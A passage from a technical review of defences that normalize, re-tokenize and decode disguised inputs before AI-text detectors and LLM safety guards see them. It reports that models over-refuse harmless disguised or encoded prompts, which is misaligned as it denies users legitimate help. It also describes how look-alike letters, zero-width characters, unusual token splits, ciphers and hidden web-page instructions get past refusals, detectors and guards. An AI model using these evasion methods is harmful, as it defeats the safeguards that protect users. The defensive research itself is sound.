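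RAID has twelve variants of each human article. Three of its attacks change only look-alike letters, zero-width spaces or ordinary spacing, so normalization turns their output back into the original article. The usual removal of duplicates then discarded these copies, and the classifier lost all its examples of the three attacks. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained after normalization, a loss of 35.4 percent. The three variants would make up only a quarter of an evenly spread sample, so either the sample was uneven or other variants became duplicates too.

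Mady and colleagues trained a detector on raw or normalized text, with and without an extra branch of handcrafted features such as measures of vocabulary and sentence length, and tested each version on both raw and normalized text. They submitted all eight combinations to RAID's test of 672,000 texts, whose labels were hidden from them. The extra branch lowered the detection rate whichever text was used for training and testing. The table shows the four results without it, as the percentage of AI-written texts caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of human texts.

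| Training text | Test text | Caught, all texts | Caught, texts with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |

The detector trained on normalized text and tested on raw text performed by far the worst, although it did about as well as the others on texts with no attack. It caught 11.05 percent of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1.12 percent of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.78 and 73.80 percent. Training on raw text and normalizing the test text raised both to 96.98 percent, the same as for texts with no attack. Results for the other ten categories hardly changed.

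Training on raw text and testing on normalized text gave the best overall result, but it beat normalizing both by only about two points, and the two results come from separately trained models. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times from different random starting points, its detection rate varied by 10.68 points, and they call gaps of a few points "indicative only". The models trained on normalized text also had about 35 percent fewer RAID examples, so the comparison mixes the effect of normalization with that of a smaller dataset.

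The normalizer removes the zero-width spaces and the listed look-alikes from the test text, so training on them should no longer help much. About 1.5 points of the two-point lead also appear on texts with no attack, so the lead looks more like the result of extra training data, or luck, than of having seen the attacks.

The comparisons between raw and normalized test text are more reliable, because each uses a single trained model and changes only its input. Normalizing the test text gained 15 points for the model trained on normalized text and 2.8 points for the model trained on raw text. Either training on raw text or normalizing the test text provides most of the protection on its own, and adding the other helps comparatively little.

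The same pattern appeared in Fast-DetectGPT, which scores how predictable a text is to a language model and uses no trained classifier. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. Normalization raised the AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alikes, and changed it by at most 0.025 on the other categories. The common cause is probably the tokenizer, since the three that Mady and colleagues measured split altered text into 3.4 to 4.1 times as many tokens.

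Normalizing the test text also slightly lowered detection for the model trained on raw text, by 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of the twelve categories. On three other test sets with no altered characters, the average accuracy of the four models stayed within 0.41 points. Running the normalizer on English text that does not need it is therefore nearly harmless.

The practical lesson for a safety team is to store training examples raw, because a detector trained on cleaned prompts and then run on unnormalized traffic has the setup in the worst row of the table. Training on more attack examples can also make detection worse on other data. When Mady and colleagues trained on about six times as many RAID attacks, detection rose by 0.55 points on RAID but fell by 3.42 points on another benchmark.

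### False accusations and larger look-alike tables

Most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the AI-written texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* also alters the human-written ones, because human writing picks up invisible characters too, for instance from formatting. It tests nine detectors on the RAID and DetectRL collections, with thresholds that flag 1 percent of unaltered human documents.

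The change reverses some of the results. One detector uses log-likelihood, the average predictability of a text's tokens. Its AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when only the AI texts contained zero-width spaces, but fell to 0.576 when the human texts contained them as well. The detector had mostly been separating altered text from clean text, rather than AI text from human text. It also misclassified almost all human texts with zero-width spaces in RAID, and all of them in DetectRL, as AI-generated. Across the two collections, detection appeared to improve for 39 combinations of detector and attack when only AI texts were altered, but none showed a significant improvement when human texts were altered too.

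A detector that does better on clean text can wrongly flag more altered human text. Fast-DetectGPT with a fairly small language model flagged 2 percent of the altered human texts in RAID. With the larger pair of models that its developers recommend, it did better on clean text but flagged 99.9 percent of the altered human texts.

The normalization step deleted zero-width characters, replaced 47 look-alike characters and applied NFKC. It restored 97 percent of the documents with zero-width spaces byte for byte, and the other 3 percent differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original. Every detector, including the one based on log-likelihood, then performed as it had on clean text. Normalization most helped innocent writers, whose text would otherwise have been flagged because of characters they could not see.

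Look-alike letters were harder to normalize. After cleaning, detection rates on RAID returned to between 86 and 104 percent of their original values. *Attacking Only Half the Data* also tested the full table from Technical Standard 39, which has 1,861 entries that map to ASCII characters.

| | 47 look-alikes | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substitutions reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
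| Clean RAID documents altered | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full table reversed more substitutions, especially on DetectRL, but it did not consistently improve detection on RAID, where recovery ranged from 80 to 105 percent. It also changed about one in seven clean documents and caused four detectors to flag more clean human-written text as AI-generated. These problems arise partly because the table replaces a character with a letter that looks like it, which may not be the original letter. A disguised capital I, for example, can come back as a lowercase l.

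This is a good reason not to rewrite text with the full table, but a weaker reason to rely on the short one. The short table covers almost exactly the characters that RAID's attack uses. It missed more than a third of the substitutions in DetectRL's attack, which uses other characters, and an attacker who knew the table could evade it by using only letters outside it. One compromise is to rewrite text with the short table and use the full one only to count suspicious characters in the raw text. A false match in the count would then make the text look slightly more suspicious without changing its words.

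Normalizing characters does not undo changes to words. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 74 percent of AI texts before the attack. It caught 30 percent after the attack replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, and normalization restored none of the altered documents.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* also tried paraphrasing every document before detection to override any changes the attacker had made. In a test with 100 human and 100 AI documents, this lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 even without an attack, because the paraphraser replaced the style that the detector relies on.

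### Web pages in retrieval systems

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can plant a prompt injection. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a benchmark of 6,200 social-media-style pages with instructions hidden in five ways, and measured how often a model followed them.

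| Hiding place | No defence | Unicode normalization | HTML sanitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 33.1% | 12.3% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% | 9.8% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% | 11.1% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.0% |

Normalization here meant applying NFKC and removing control and zero-width characters. It cut the success of zero-width attacks by two thirds but barely affected other attacks. The HTML sanitizer, which neutralizes hidden parts of a page but does not judge individual sentences, had almost no effect on zero-width attacks but worked well on three of the other attacks. Combining both with a rule that the model must cite a source for every sentence reduced the average attack success rate from 24.9 to 4.7 percent.

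These figures describe how the target model behaved and don't directly measure detection. They also don't show that deleting invisible characters always neutralizes an instruction. Deletion works when those characters carry the instruction, but when they only break up visible words, it leaves the instruction in place and makes it easier for the model to read. In that case, the detector needs the repaired copy, but the model would be safer without it.

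Normalization added less than half a percent to the response time, while the sanitizer added about 3 percent. Its benefit was smaller on 2,350 real web pages than in the zero-width test, as expected with a mixture of attacks. Normalization lowered the attack success rate from 22.7 to 19.1 percent for the original attacks and from 28.9 to 22.2 percent for attacks that testers had adapted.

Guo and Wei attributed 31 percent of the attacks that got through the defences to invisible or look-alike characters inside blocks of computer code. Normalization can miss these characters when the pipeline preserves code unchanged. It makes sense to preserve code, because NFKC can change the text that a program prints or compares, and a programmer who asks why two strings don't match may need the model to see the odd character. The pipeline can keep the code unchanged in the model's copy and still normalize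 it in the detector's copy.

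## Handling text that can be split into tokens in several ways

Two messages with identical bytes can reach a model as different inputs, because most strings can be split into tokens in several ways. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin". The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models splits the word into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin".

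There are 64 ways to cut a seven-letter word into consecutive pieces, counting the uncut word, and a cut is a valid token sequence if all its pieces are in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The number of valid sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. The canonical tokenization is the one the tokenizer produces. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token. To split a string, the tokenizer applies these merges in the order it learned them until no more apply. A string therefore always gets the same tokens, and developers train models almost entirely on canonical sequences.

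*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) measures how far a token sequence is from the canonical one by its depth, the number of extra tokens. The word "tokenization" is canonically split into "token" and "ization", so splitting it into "token", "iza" and "tion" has depth 1. Splitting "penguin" into "peng" and "uin" has depth 0 even though it isn't canonical, because it replaces two tokens with two others. A check for non-canonical sequences therefore has to compare the tokens, not just the sequence lengths.

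Models can usually understand text split into unusual tokens, probably because word fragments are common in ordinary training data. When Geh and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only gradually as the tokens moved away from the canonical ones. Safety training carries over less reliably to such text, and Geh and colleagues found that unusual tokens can get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

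### Two sources of unusual splits

To supply an unusual token sequence directly, a caller must submit token numbers instead of text. Anyone running a model on their own computer can do this, and some commercial interfaces allow it too.

The detector and the target model may also have different tokenizers, which can cause trouble even when everyone submits ordinary text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) took 100 random sequences from the tokenizer of DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classifiers, and split the same text with the tokenizer of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens on average, though the gap is probably smaller for ordinary prose because the sequences were random. *TokenBreak* (2025) found that some detectors, depending on the kind of tokenizer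 they use, misclassify altered text that the target model still understands.

### Re-encoding and the round-trip check

A service that accepts only text tokenizes it on its own server, so the target model always receives the canonical sequence, even if the sender found an unusual sequence for the same text on their own machine. A service that accepts token numbers can get the same protection by decoding them to text and encoding the text again. Unlike removing invisible or look-alike characters, this re-encoding never changes the message's text, but it leaves no sign that anyone submitted an unusual sequence.

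Geh and colleagues object that re-encoding solves the problem completely only if each string has a single token sequence and vice versa, which is not true of real tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, has 309,862 pairs of tokens that stand for the same string. This objection seems mistaken, because if each string had only one sequence, there would be no unusual tokenizations to defend against. When tokens are duplicates, re-encoding loses the caller's choice between them, but the model still receives the tokenizer's own choice. Geh and colleagues also raise two stronger objections: some customers need to submit tokens, for instance to fine-tune a model, and a rule on a company's server does not protect models that people run themselves.

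Re-encoding could also create reserved tokens, which chat systems use to mark where a user's turn or a tool's result begins. If a message spells out such a marker in ordinary tokens, decoding and re-encoding the message could turn the harmless spelling into the real marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that every widely deployed chat tokenizer lets text from an attacker produce reserved tokens. The server should therefore treat the names of these tokens as plain text. The paper proposes a way to do this without losing any content, but its method leaves the words of the marker in the message. In one kind of attack, where a message imitates the system's instructions, leaving those words in raised the average rate at which models complied from 46.9 to 68.0 percent.

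The round-trip check keeps the evidence that plain re-encoding discards. For a submitted sequence *t*, the server computes

*t*′ = encode(decode(*t*))

and compares *t*′ with *t*. It passes *t*′ to the target model, and if the two differ, it records *t* and tells the detector. This costs little more than re-encoding alone.

The comparison has to cover the whole prompt. "peng" and "uin" each pass the check separately because each is a single token, but the joined sequence fails. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, uses the check to discard token sequences that no text could produce. Earlier toolkits checked only the part an attack had added. Checking the whole conversation caught 2 percent more invalid sequences over 3,000 runs, and 94 percent of the runs contained at least one of them.

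Models sometimes generate non-canonical sequences themselves, so a mismatch does not prove an attack. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Compatible HTTP Server On Policy Correction* describes a model that generates "Skinny" as two tokens, which re-encoding may not reproduce. Chat software can also cause mismatches. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, warns that the template that assembles a conversation may trim spaces or repack the model's reasoning, giving an earlier message different tokens in a later turn.

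Wolf and colleagues found that about one token in 10,000 was non-canonical in the output of a model they had fine-tuned on ordinary tokenizations. If these tokens occur independently, about one in ten answers of 1,000 tokens contains at least one. A benign program that sends the tokens of such an answer back as part of a longer conversation would fail the check. An alarm at every mismatch would therefore have the same problem as the flag for invisible characters in a service with 500 benign carriers.

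The server can avoid most of these false alarms by storing the tokens it generated and accepting them when they come back unchanged. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option in its widely used server that returns the exact tokens of both the prompt and the response. The size of the mismatch also helps identify false alarms. A stray token from an earlier answer changes one word, while the unusual sequences in one of Wolf and colleagues' analyses had about 2.7 times as many tokens as the canonical ones. A detector could use the number of changed tokens as a feature, as long as it also counts replacements that leave the length the same.

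### The refusal signal inside the model

To find out why refusals fail, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, in this case at the last token of the prompt. Using only canonical tokenizations, the researchers trained one probe to separate harmful from benign prompts and the other to sort harmful prompts into six topics.

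The first probe recognized all 63 harmful test prompts in their canonical form. It recognized 60.3 percent with random splits of the same depth as the attack, and 31.7 percent with splits that a search program had chosen to make the model comply. The topic probe's score fell from 76.2 to 58.7 percent with both kinds of split. The search had therefore weakened the signal that leads to refusal, but had damaged the model's representation of the topic no more than random splitting did.

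In an earlier version of the experiment, a newly trained probe did no better, so the signal had not simply moved somewhere the original probe could not find it. The rest of the refusal mechanism still worked. Wolf and colleagues took 80 prompts on which the attack had succeeded and added the average difference between harmful and benign prompts to the model's internal state. The model then refused 78.7 percent of them. This explains the failure, but the addition would make a poor defence because it also made the model refuse 55 percent of benign prompts.

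A developer can use such a probe as a detector that needs little compute. If the model receives unusual tokens, both the probe and the refusals it is meant to back up fail.

### From random retokenization to consistency training

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an early defence against attacks that append an optimized string of gibberish to a harmful request. The researchers guessed that the string relied on an exact combination of tokens, so they made the tokenizer skip merges at random, which splits the same text into more, shorter tokens.

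Skipping 40 percent of merges cut attack success from 79 to 52 percent on the Vicuna model and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco, but raised it from 70 to 78 percent on Falcon. The quality of ordinary answers also fell, with Vicuna's win rate against a reference model dropping from 54.4 to 47.6 percent. Vicuna also complied with 11 percent of plain harmful requests, up from 6 percent. Jain and colleagues concluded that models are bad at refusing when something disrupts the normal tokenization, and suggested training them on randomly split text.

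The later results suggest that random retokenization is a bad defence for a model without such training. On OLMo-2-7B, Wolf and colleagues found that random splits with 21 to 40 extra tokens produced an unsafe response in 22.8 percent of attempts, compared with none for canonical prompts. Splitting every prompt at random may disrupt some gibberish strings, but it also weakens the model's refusals of plain harmful requests.

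Training on random splits works better, but it matters which text the developer splits. *StochasTok*, a method from Sims and colleagues, splits both the prompt and the answer that the model learns to write. Let X be the answer's text and T its random tokenization. Wolf and colleagues prove that the average training loss then satisfies

E[−log P(T)] ≥ E[−log P(X)] + H(T|X)

where P is the probability the model assigns and H(T|X) is the randomness that the tokenizer adds. The model has to spend some of its effort on predicting arbitrary splits. Splitting only the prompt adds no such term, because the new tokens spell the same text and therefore contain the same information about the answer.

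Models trained on heavily split answers also produced heavily split text. At one setting, 92 percent of their output tokens were non-canonical, compared with less than 0.1 percent when only the prompts were split. A round-trip check would be pointless for a model trained on split answers at that setting, since almost every answer would fail.

Consistency training splits only the prompt. A frozen copy of the model reads the canonical version of a prompt and writes a continuation. The copy in training reads the same prompt in unusual tokens, and the loss is

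Σⱼ KL( π_ref(· | *t*_c, *y*_<ⱼ) ‖ π_θ(· | *t*, *y*_<ⱼ) )

Here *t*_c is the canonical prompt, *t* the unusual one and *y*_<ⱼ the continuation before position *j*. KL measures how far the trained model's next-token prediction, π_θ, is from the frozen copy's, π_ref. For each prompt, Wolf and colleagues drew eight random tokenizations, which were on average 3.62 times as long as the canonical one, and trained on the two with the largest loss. They also trained on the canonical version to keep ordinary behaviour stable. The method needs no correct answers or safety labels.

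The table gives their main results for OLMo-2-7B. Attack success is the share of 200 harmful requests that produced an unsafe response after a search against that model for unusual tokens. The safe prompts are 250 harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval).

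| Training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| Canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok, light splitting | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Split prompts with fixed answers | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency training | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |

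Consistency training nearly eliminated the attack, and the probe's accuracy under attack rose from 31.7 to 92.1 percent. It lowered benchmark accuracy about as much as fine-tuning on canonical prompts did, so most of the loss probably comes from fine-tuning itself. The high refusal rate in the fourth row is less certain, because two more runs with different random seeds gave 9.2 and 11.0 percent. All the attack success rates are probably too high. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wolf and colleagues read 56 responses that their automatic judge had labeled unsafe, and only 39 complied with the harmful request.

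The training prompts have to include harmful ones. After training on benign prompts alone, attack success was 31.5 percent, about the same as after training on canonical prompts. This model's internal states for split harmful prompts had moved about three quarters of the way toward the canonical ones, but the probe still recognized only 33.3 percent of the attacked prompts. Harmful prompts seem to be necessary because they elicit refusals that the model can learn to reproduce under unusual tokens. Training also worked less well when the prompts were split less finely. With splits 1.28 times the canonical length, attack success fell only to 16.5 percent.

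The method had worse side effects on smaller models. On Llama-3.2-3B it cut attack success from 32.0 to 0.5 percent, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 6 to 19 percent and the instruction score fell by 21.6 points. On gemma-3-4b, attack success fell from 38.5 to 9.5 percent and refusals did not rise, but the instruction score fell by 22.7 points.

The effect on other attacks was mixed. Eight random character substitutions made the original OLMo model respond unsafely to 19.5 percent of harmful prompts, and the trained model to at most 1 percent, although its training had included no misspellings. But attacks that append an optimized string succeeded more often after training, rising from 65.5 to 81.6 percent on OLMo and from 46.5 to 73.5 percent on gemma. A variant of the training that matches the model's internal states at the end of the prompt made both kinds of attack less successful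 on all three models, but it lowered gemma's mathematics score by 54 points. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) presents random splitting during training as a promising general defence, but its evidence comes from accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is a poor indicator of whether a model still refuses harmful prompts.

### What remains for a detector

A detector that shares the target's tokenizer can read exactly the sequence the target will read, but it may not be able to use all the evidence in it. Llama Guard has the same tokenizer as Llama 3, yet Geh and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests it missed in one collection rose from 3.27 to 16.15 percent when it received them as unusual token sequences. Llama Guard is also a language model trained on canonical text, so it has much the same weakness as the model it protects. Meta's *Prompt Guard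 2* lists a tokenization fix against such attacks among the improvements to a later detector.

Re-encoding gives the detector text in the form it was trained on, which should bring the miss rate back down to 3.27 percent. The round-trip check adds evidence that the text was disguised. The canonical sequence spells the same message, so there is no reason to give either model the original, which only needs to go to the check and the log.

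Some evidence survives re-encoding because it is a property of the text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting enciphered and otherwise disguised prompts by the average number of characters per token, since tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces. A server can calculate this average from the canonical sequence with very little computation. The method does not detect a plain sentence encoded in unusual tokens, because the sentence's canonical form is normal. It would also need separate thresholds for different languages, because tokenizers trained mostly on English split many other languages into short pieces too.

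Two detectors with different tokenizers may reveal attacks that two similar detectors would both miss. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* runs a second safety classifier beside the main one and treats disagreement between their scores as a sign of attack. This works when an attacker has optimized the text against only one of them. Such attacks transferred poorly between classifiers of different families, and the paper suggests, but does not test, that different tokenizers are the reason.

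Consistency training canonicalizes the prompt inside the model. On attacked prompts, it reduced the squared distance between the internal states for the unusual and canonical versions from 0.583 to 0.013, relative to the size of the canonical state. A probe reading these states can detect harm again, but it has much less evidence that the tokens were unusual. The original tokens are still in the input, so a server that runs the round-trip check before the model keeps that evidence.

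Training is the only one of these defences that comes with the model's weights. It protects a company that hosts an open model and accepts tokens from customers without checking them. It offers much less protection when the attacker runs the model because, as Jain and colleagues point out, someone with the weights can remove the safety training by fine-tuning and doesn't need unusual tokens.

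## Decoding ciphers and other encodings before moderation

Normalizing a message's characters and re-encoding its tokens does not decode a cipher or an encoding such as Base64. Base64 writes any data in 64 ordinary characters, none of which looks odd on its own. Few people can read the result, but many language models can. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that large models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had probably learned Base64 from their general training data, while their safety training probably contained nothing like it, so they had not been taught to refuse requests written in it. The paper called this mismatched generalization.

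An encoding is useful to an attacker only if the target model can read it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could not decode Base64. For two larger Qwen2.5 models, about a fifth of Base64 requests produced answers above a fairly low threshold of harmfulness. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that under jailbreaks, most of which used ciphers, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent. It also found that an automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Newer models are stronger still, so a defender should assume that the target can read any common encoding.

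### What guards and models miss

Safety classifiers, often called guards, tend to be much smaller than the models they protect. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in 19 encodings. Llama Guard blocked 98 of the prompts in plain text, and WildGuard blocked 99. Across 12 ciphers and byte encodings, including Base64, hexadecimal and Morse code, WildGuard blocked none and Llama Guard blocked only two, both in the same cipher. Both guards did far better when the letters stayed recognizable. They blocked 92 and 75 prompts, respectively, when these were written with look-alike letters, and 83 and 71 with zero-width characters.

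A guard may pass an encoded prompt because it cannot read it, or it may recognize the harmful content and still return the wrong verdict. More training on verdicts can fix only the second fault. To tell the two faults apart, *Unread or Unenforced?* used a probe trained on the guards' internal states for plain text. For prompts with zero-width characters, the probe found harmful content in about 8 of 100 that Llama Guard passed and 7 of 100 that WildGuard passed.

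The probe produced no usable result for ciphers. An early analysis suggested that Llama Guard recognized 77 percent of the prompts in one cipher while blocking none, and this result passed a test that controlled for prompt length. But the model that Llama Guard is built on could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe had probably picked up surface features of the encoded text.

The zeros also show that neither guard treats a cipher as a warning sign, because a guard that did would have blocked at least some of those prompts without decoding them. A pipeline that uses the encoding as evidence therefore has to supply that evidence separately.

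Decoding can greatly help a guard read encoded prompts. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that decodes prompts before classifying them. The guard stopped 94.05 percent of prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak, while existing guards stopped between 28.67 and 57.65 percent.

Target models have a milder form of the same trouble. Arabic speakers online often write in Arabizi, which spells Arabic with Latin letters and digits. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, sent 200 harmful requests to ten open models in both Arabic script and Arabizi. On average the models refused 93.2 percent of the requests in Arabic script and 25.4 percent of those in Arabizi. But only 5.0 percent of the Arabizi replies addressed the request without refusing it, and 64.2 percent were about something else.

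The models could often work out the meaning when asked to. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning from four similar ones in 78.5 percent of trials, yet it refused only 5 percent of the Arabizi requests. A benchmark that counts every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack would badly overstate the danger here, because no model addressed more than 14 percent of the Arabizi requests. That highest rate came from the largest model tested, so the result is less reassuring for stronger models.

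### Finding and decoding the text

The usual remedy is to look for text that may be encoded, decode a copy, give that copy to the detector, and record that the original was encoded. Decoding has to come before case folding because case folding would garble Base64.

Many ordinary strings happen to be valid in some encoding. "Facade" is also three bytes in hexadecimal, and "test" is valid Base64 for three bytes of nonsense. ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher, turns "green" into "terra". The pipeline therefore has to accept a decoding only if it produces readable text or a known type of file. A wrong guess does little damage as long as the detector also receives the original text.

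The decoders a scanner needs depend on what it can already read. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied shopping agents that use Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Merchants control the product descriptions these agents read, so the researchers built a scanner to look for planted instructions.

| Form of the planted text | Caught without a decoder? | Proposed addition |
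|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, zero-width characters, wide letters | Yes | – |
| HTML character codes, HTML comments, code blocks | Yes | – |
| Prose in six languages | Yes | – |
| Base64 | No | Base64 decoder |
| URL encoding, the percent-sign notation in web addresses | No | URL decoder |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly | Reassembly of the pieces |

The results are ticks rather than rates, so they show which decoders are missing but not how well the scanner works on each form. The scanner is also only a secondary defence. The main defence compares the signed shopping cart with the product listing and does not depend on reading the merchant's prose.

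Louck and colleagues did not test nested encodings, in which one encoding contains another. For these, they propose decoding until the text stops changing and scanning it at every level. Scanning every level addresses the danger of double decoding that MITRE warned about.

Decoding until the text stops changing is riskier. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so a program that kept applying it would never stop. Compressed data can expand to many times its original size. If a pipeline tries five decoders at each of four levels, it may have up to 780 texts to scan. It can reduce this number by skipping texts it has already seen and dropping any that make no sense as text, data or another encoding, but it still needs limits on depth and size. The pipeline should send any message that reaches a limit to the detector, with a note that some of it remains undecoded. The detector can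 use the note as evidence, because few harmless messages have that many layers.

Often only part of a message is encoded. The decoded passage should then go back into its original place in the copy, because the surrounding words may change its meaning. For example, someone who pastes an encoded spam message and asks to have it decoded is making a harmless request.

Some text has no single correct decoding. ITRANS, a system for typing Hindi with Latin letters, converts back to Hindi script by fixed rules, but Arabizi, which is Arabic typed with Latin letters and numerals, has no standard spelling. Bin Safi had five models rewrite requests in the language's usual script and then answer the rewritten version. This raised refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and writing system. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate for ITRANS requests rose from 34 to 86 percent, close to its 100 percent for the same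 requests in Hindi script. For Arabizi requests, three models' refusal rates rose by only 6 to 10 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the models sometimes decoded a harmful Arabizi word as a harmless phrase. This did little damage in the experiment because the model then answered the harmless phrase. If the detector reads the decoded copy but the target model reads the original, the same mistake could let the harmful request through. The detector should therefore get several plausible readings, or at least a measure of how uncertain the decoding is.

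### When a model does the decoding

A program can decode Base64 exactly, but it cannot undo a disguise that rewrites a request as mathematics or computer code. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the target model to undo such disguises. The model transcribed any text in an image, then restated the request in one or two plain sentences, under instructions not to answer it. A guard classified the restatement, and if it passed, the target model answered the original input.

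The table shows results for one of the two target models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one of eleven disguises, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that the system refused. With no guard, the figures were 89% and 26%.

| Guard | Original input only | Restatement only | Restatement and text before decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
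| WildGuard | 77 / 48 | 68 / 62 | 43 / 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 63 / 85 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66 / 29 | 78 / 33 | 49 / 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44 | 81 / 47 | 58 / 62 |

LlamaGuard-3 did worse when it classified only the restatement. It blocked 94 percent of harmful requests wrapped in computer code but only 21 percent of their restatements. Part of the drop came from removing the code format, which itself triggered blocks, since the same wrapping raised the false alarm rate on harmless requests from 10 to 61 percent. The restatements also lost content. The guards blocked 97.4 percent of the same requests in their original plain wording, so they would have blocked far more of the restatements if those had been faithful.

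Checking the original text as well as the decoded text lowered attack success for every guard on both targets, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts every time. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table suggests, because the harmless prompts come from a benchmark of questions that resemble harmful ones. The system refused a request whenever the guard flagged either version, so false alarms from the two checks added up. Changing the guards' thresholds reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. A classifier trained on both versions together might weigh them better than this rule does.

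### Translation into English

Translation also canonicalizes text, because it maps the same question in different languages to roughly the same English sentence. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) translates every non-English prompt into English and then runs three detectors on the result, so it can use detectors and collections of known attacks that exist only in English.

Hasan and colleagues treat the translator in *Sentra-Guard* as a trusted component, so its mistakes reach the detectors. For example, the German word "Gift" means poison, so a translator that leaves it untranslated in a sentence mixing German and English changes the meaning. Translation also removes the evidence of language mixing, which the researchers describe as a common way to avoid detection. The system then cuts the text to 64 tokens, perhaps 50 English words, so the classifier never receives the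 rest of a longer message. *Sentra-Guard* reports 99.96 percent accuracy, but a score this high may mean that the test prompts closely resembled the training data.

Translation is most useful when the detector handles only English. The ten models in Bin Safi's tests refused 92.5 percent of harmful requests in Hindi script and 98.0 percent in English, so their safety training had mostly carried over to Hindi. They failed on the romanized forms. Converting those to their usual script changes the text less than translating it and keeps more of what the writer said.

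### Harmless encoded text

A rule that blocks everything encoded would also block ordinary text. Email software encodes attachments in Base64, programmers paste code with embedded images or keys, web addresses contain URL encoding, and many people write Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters every day.

A test needs harmless prompts as well as attacks to show whether a model can still tell the two apart. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models harmful and harmless prompts written in look-alike letters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 percent of both kinds. In plain text, it had refused 92 percent of the harmful prompts and 10 percent of the harmless ones. When the prompts were disguised, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 percent of the harmful ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would make Llama look slightly safer, even though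 it no longer distinguished them from harmless ones.

Each prompt came in a template that announced an encoding, and much of Llama's reaction was to that announcement rather than to the letters. When the researchers put harmless prompts in ordinary letters into the same template, Llama refused 83 percent of them. Such a model would probably also refuse many programmers who mention that a string is encoded.

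As with the flag for invisible characters, the downside of blocking depends on harmless traffic. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and can accept 500 refusals, or 0.05 percent. Attackers send 100 messages in Base64. A classifier run on the decoded text catches 70 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless messages.

| Policy | Harmless messages with Base64 | Attacks stopped | Harmless messages refused | Refusals that were correct |
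|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block all Base64 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Block all Base64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Decode and classify | 10,000 | 70 | 100 | 41% |

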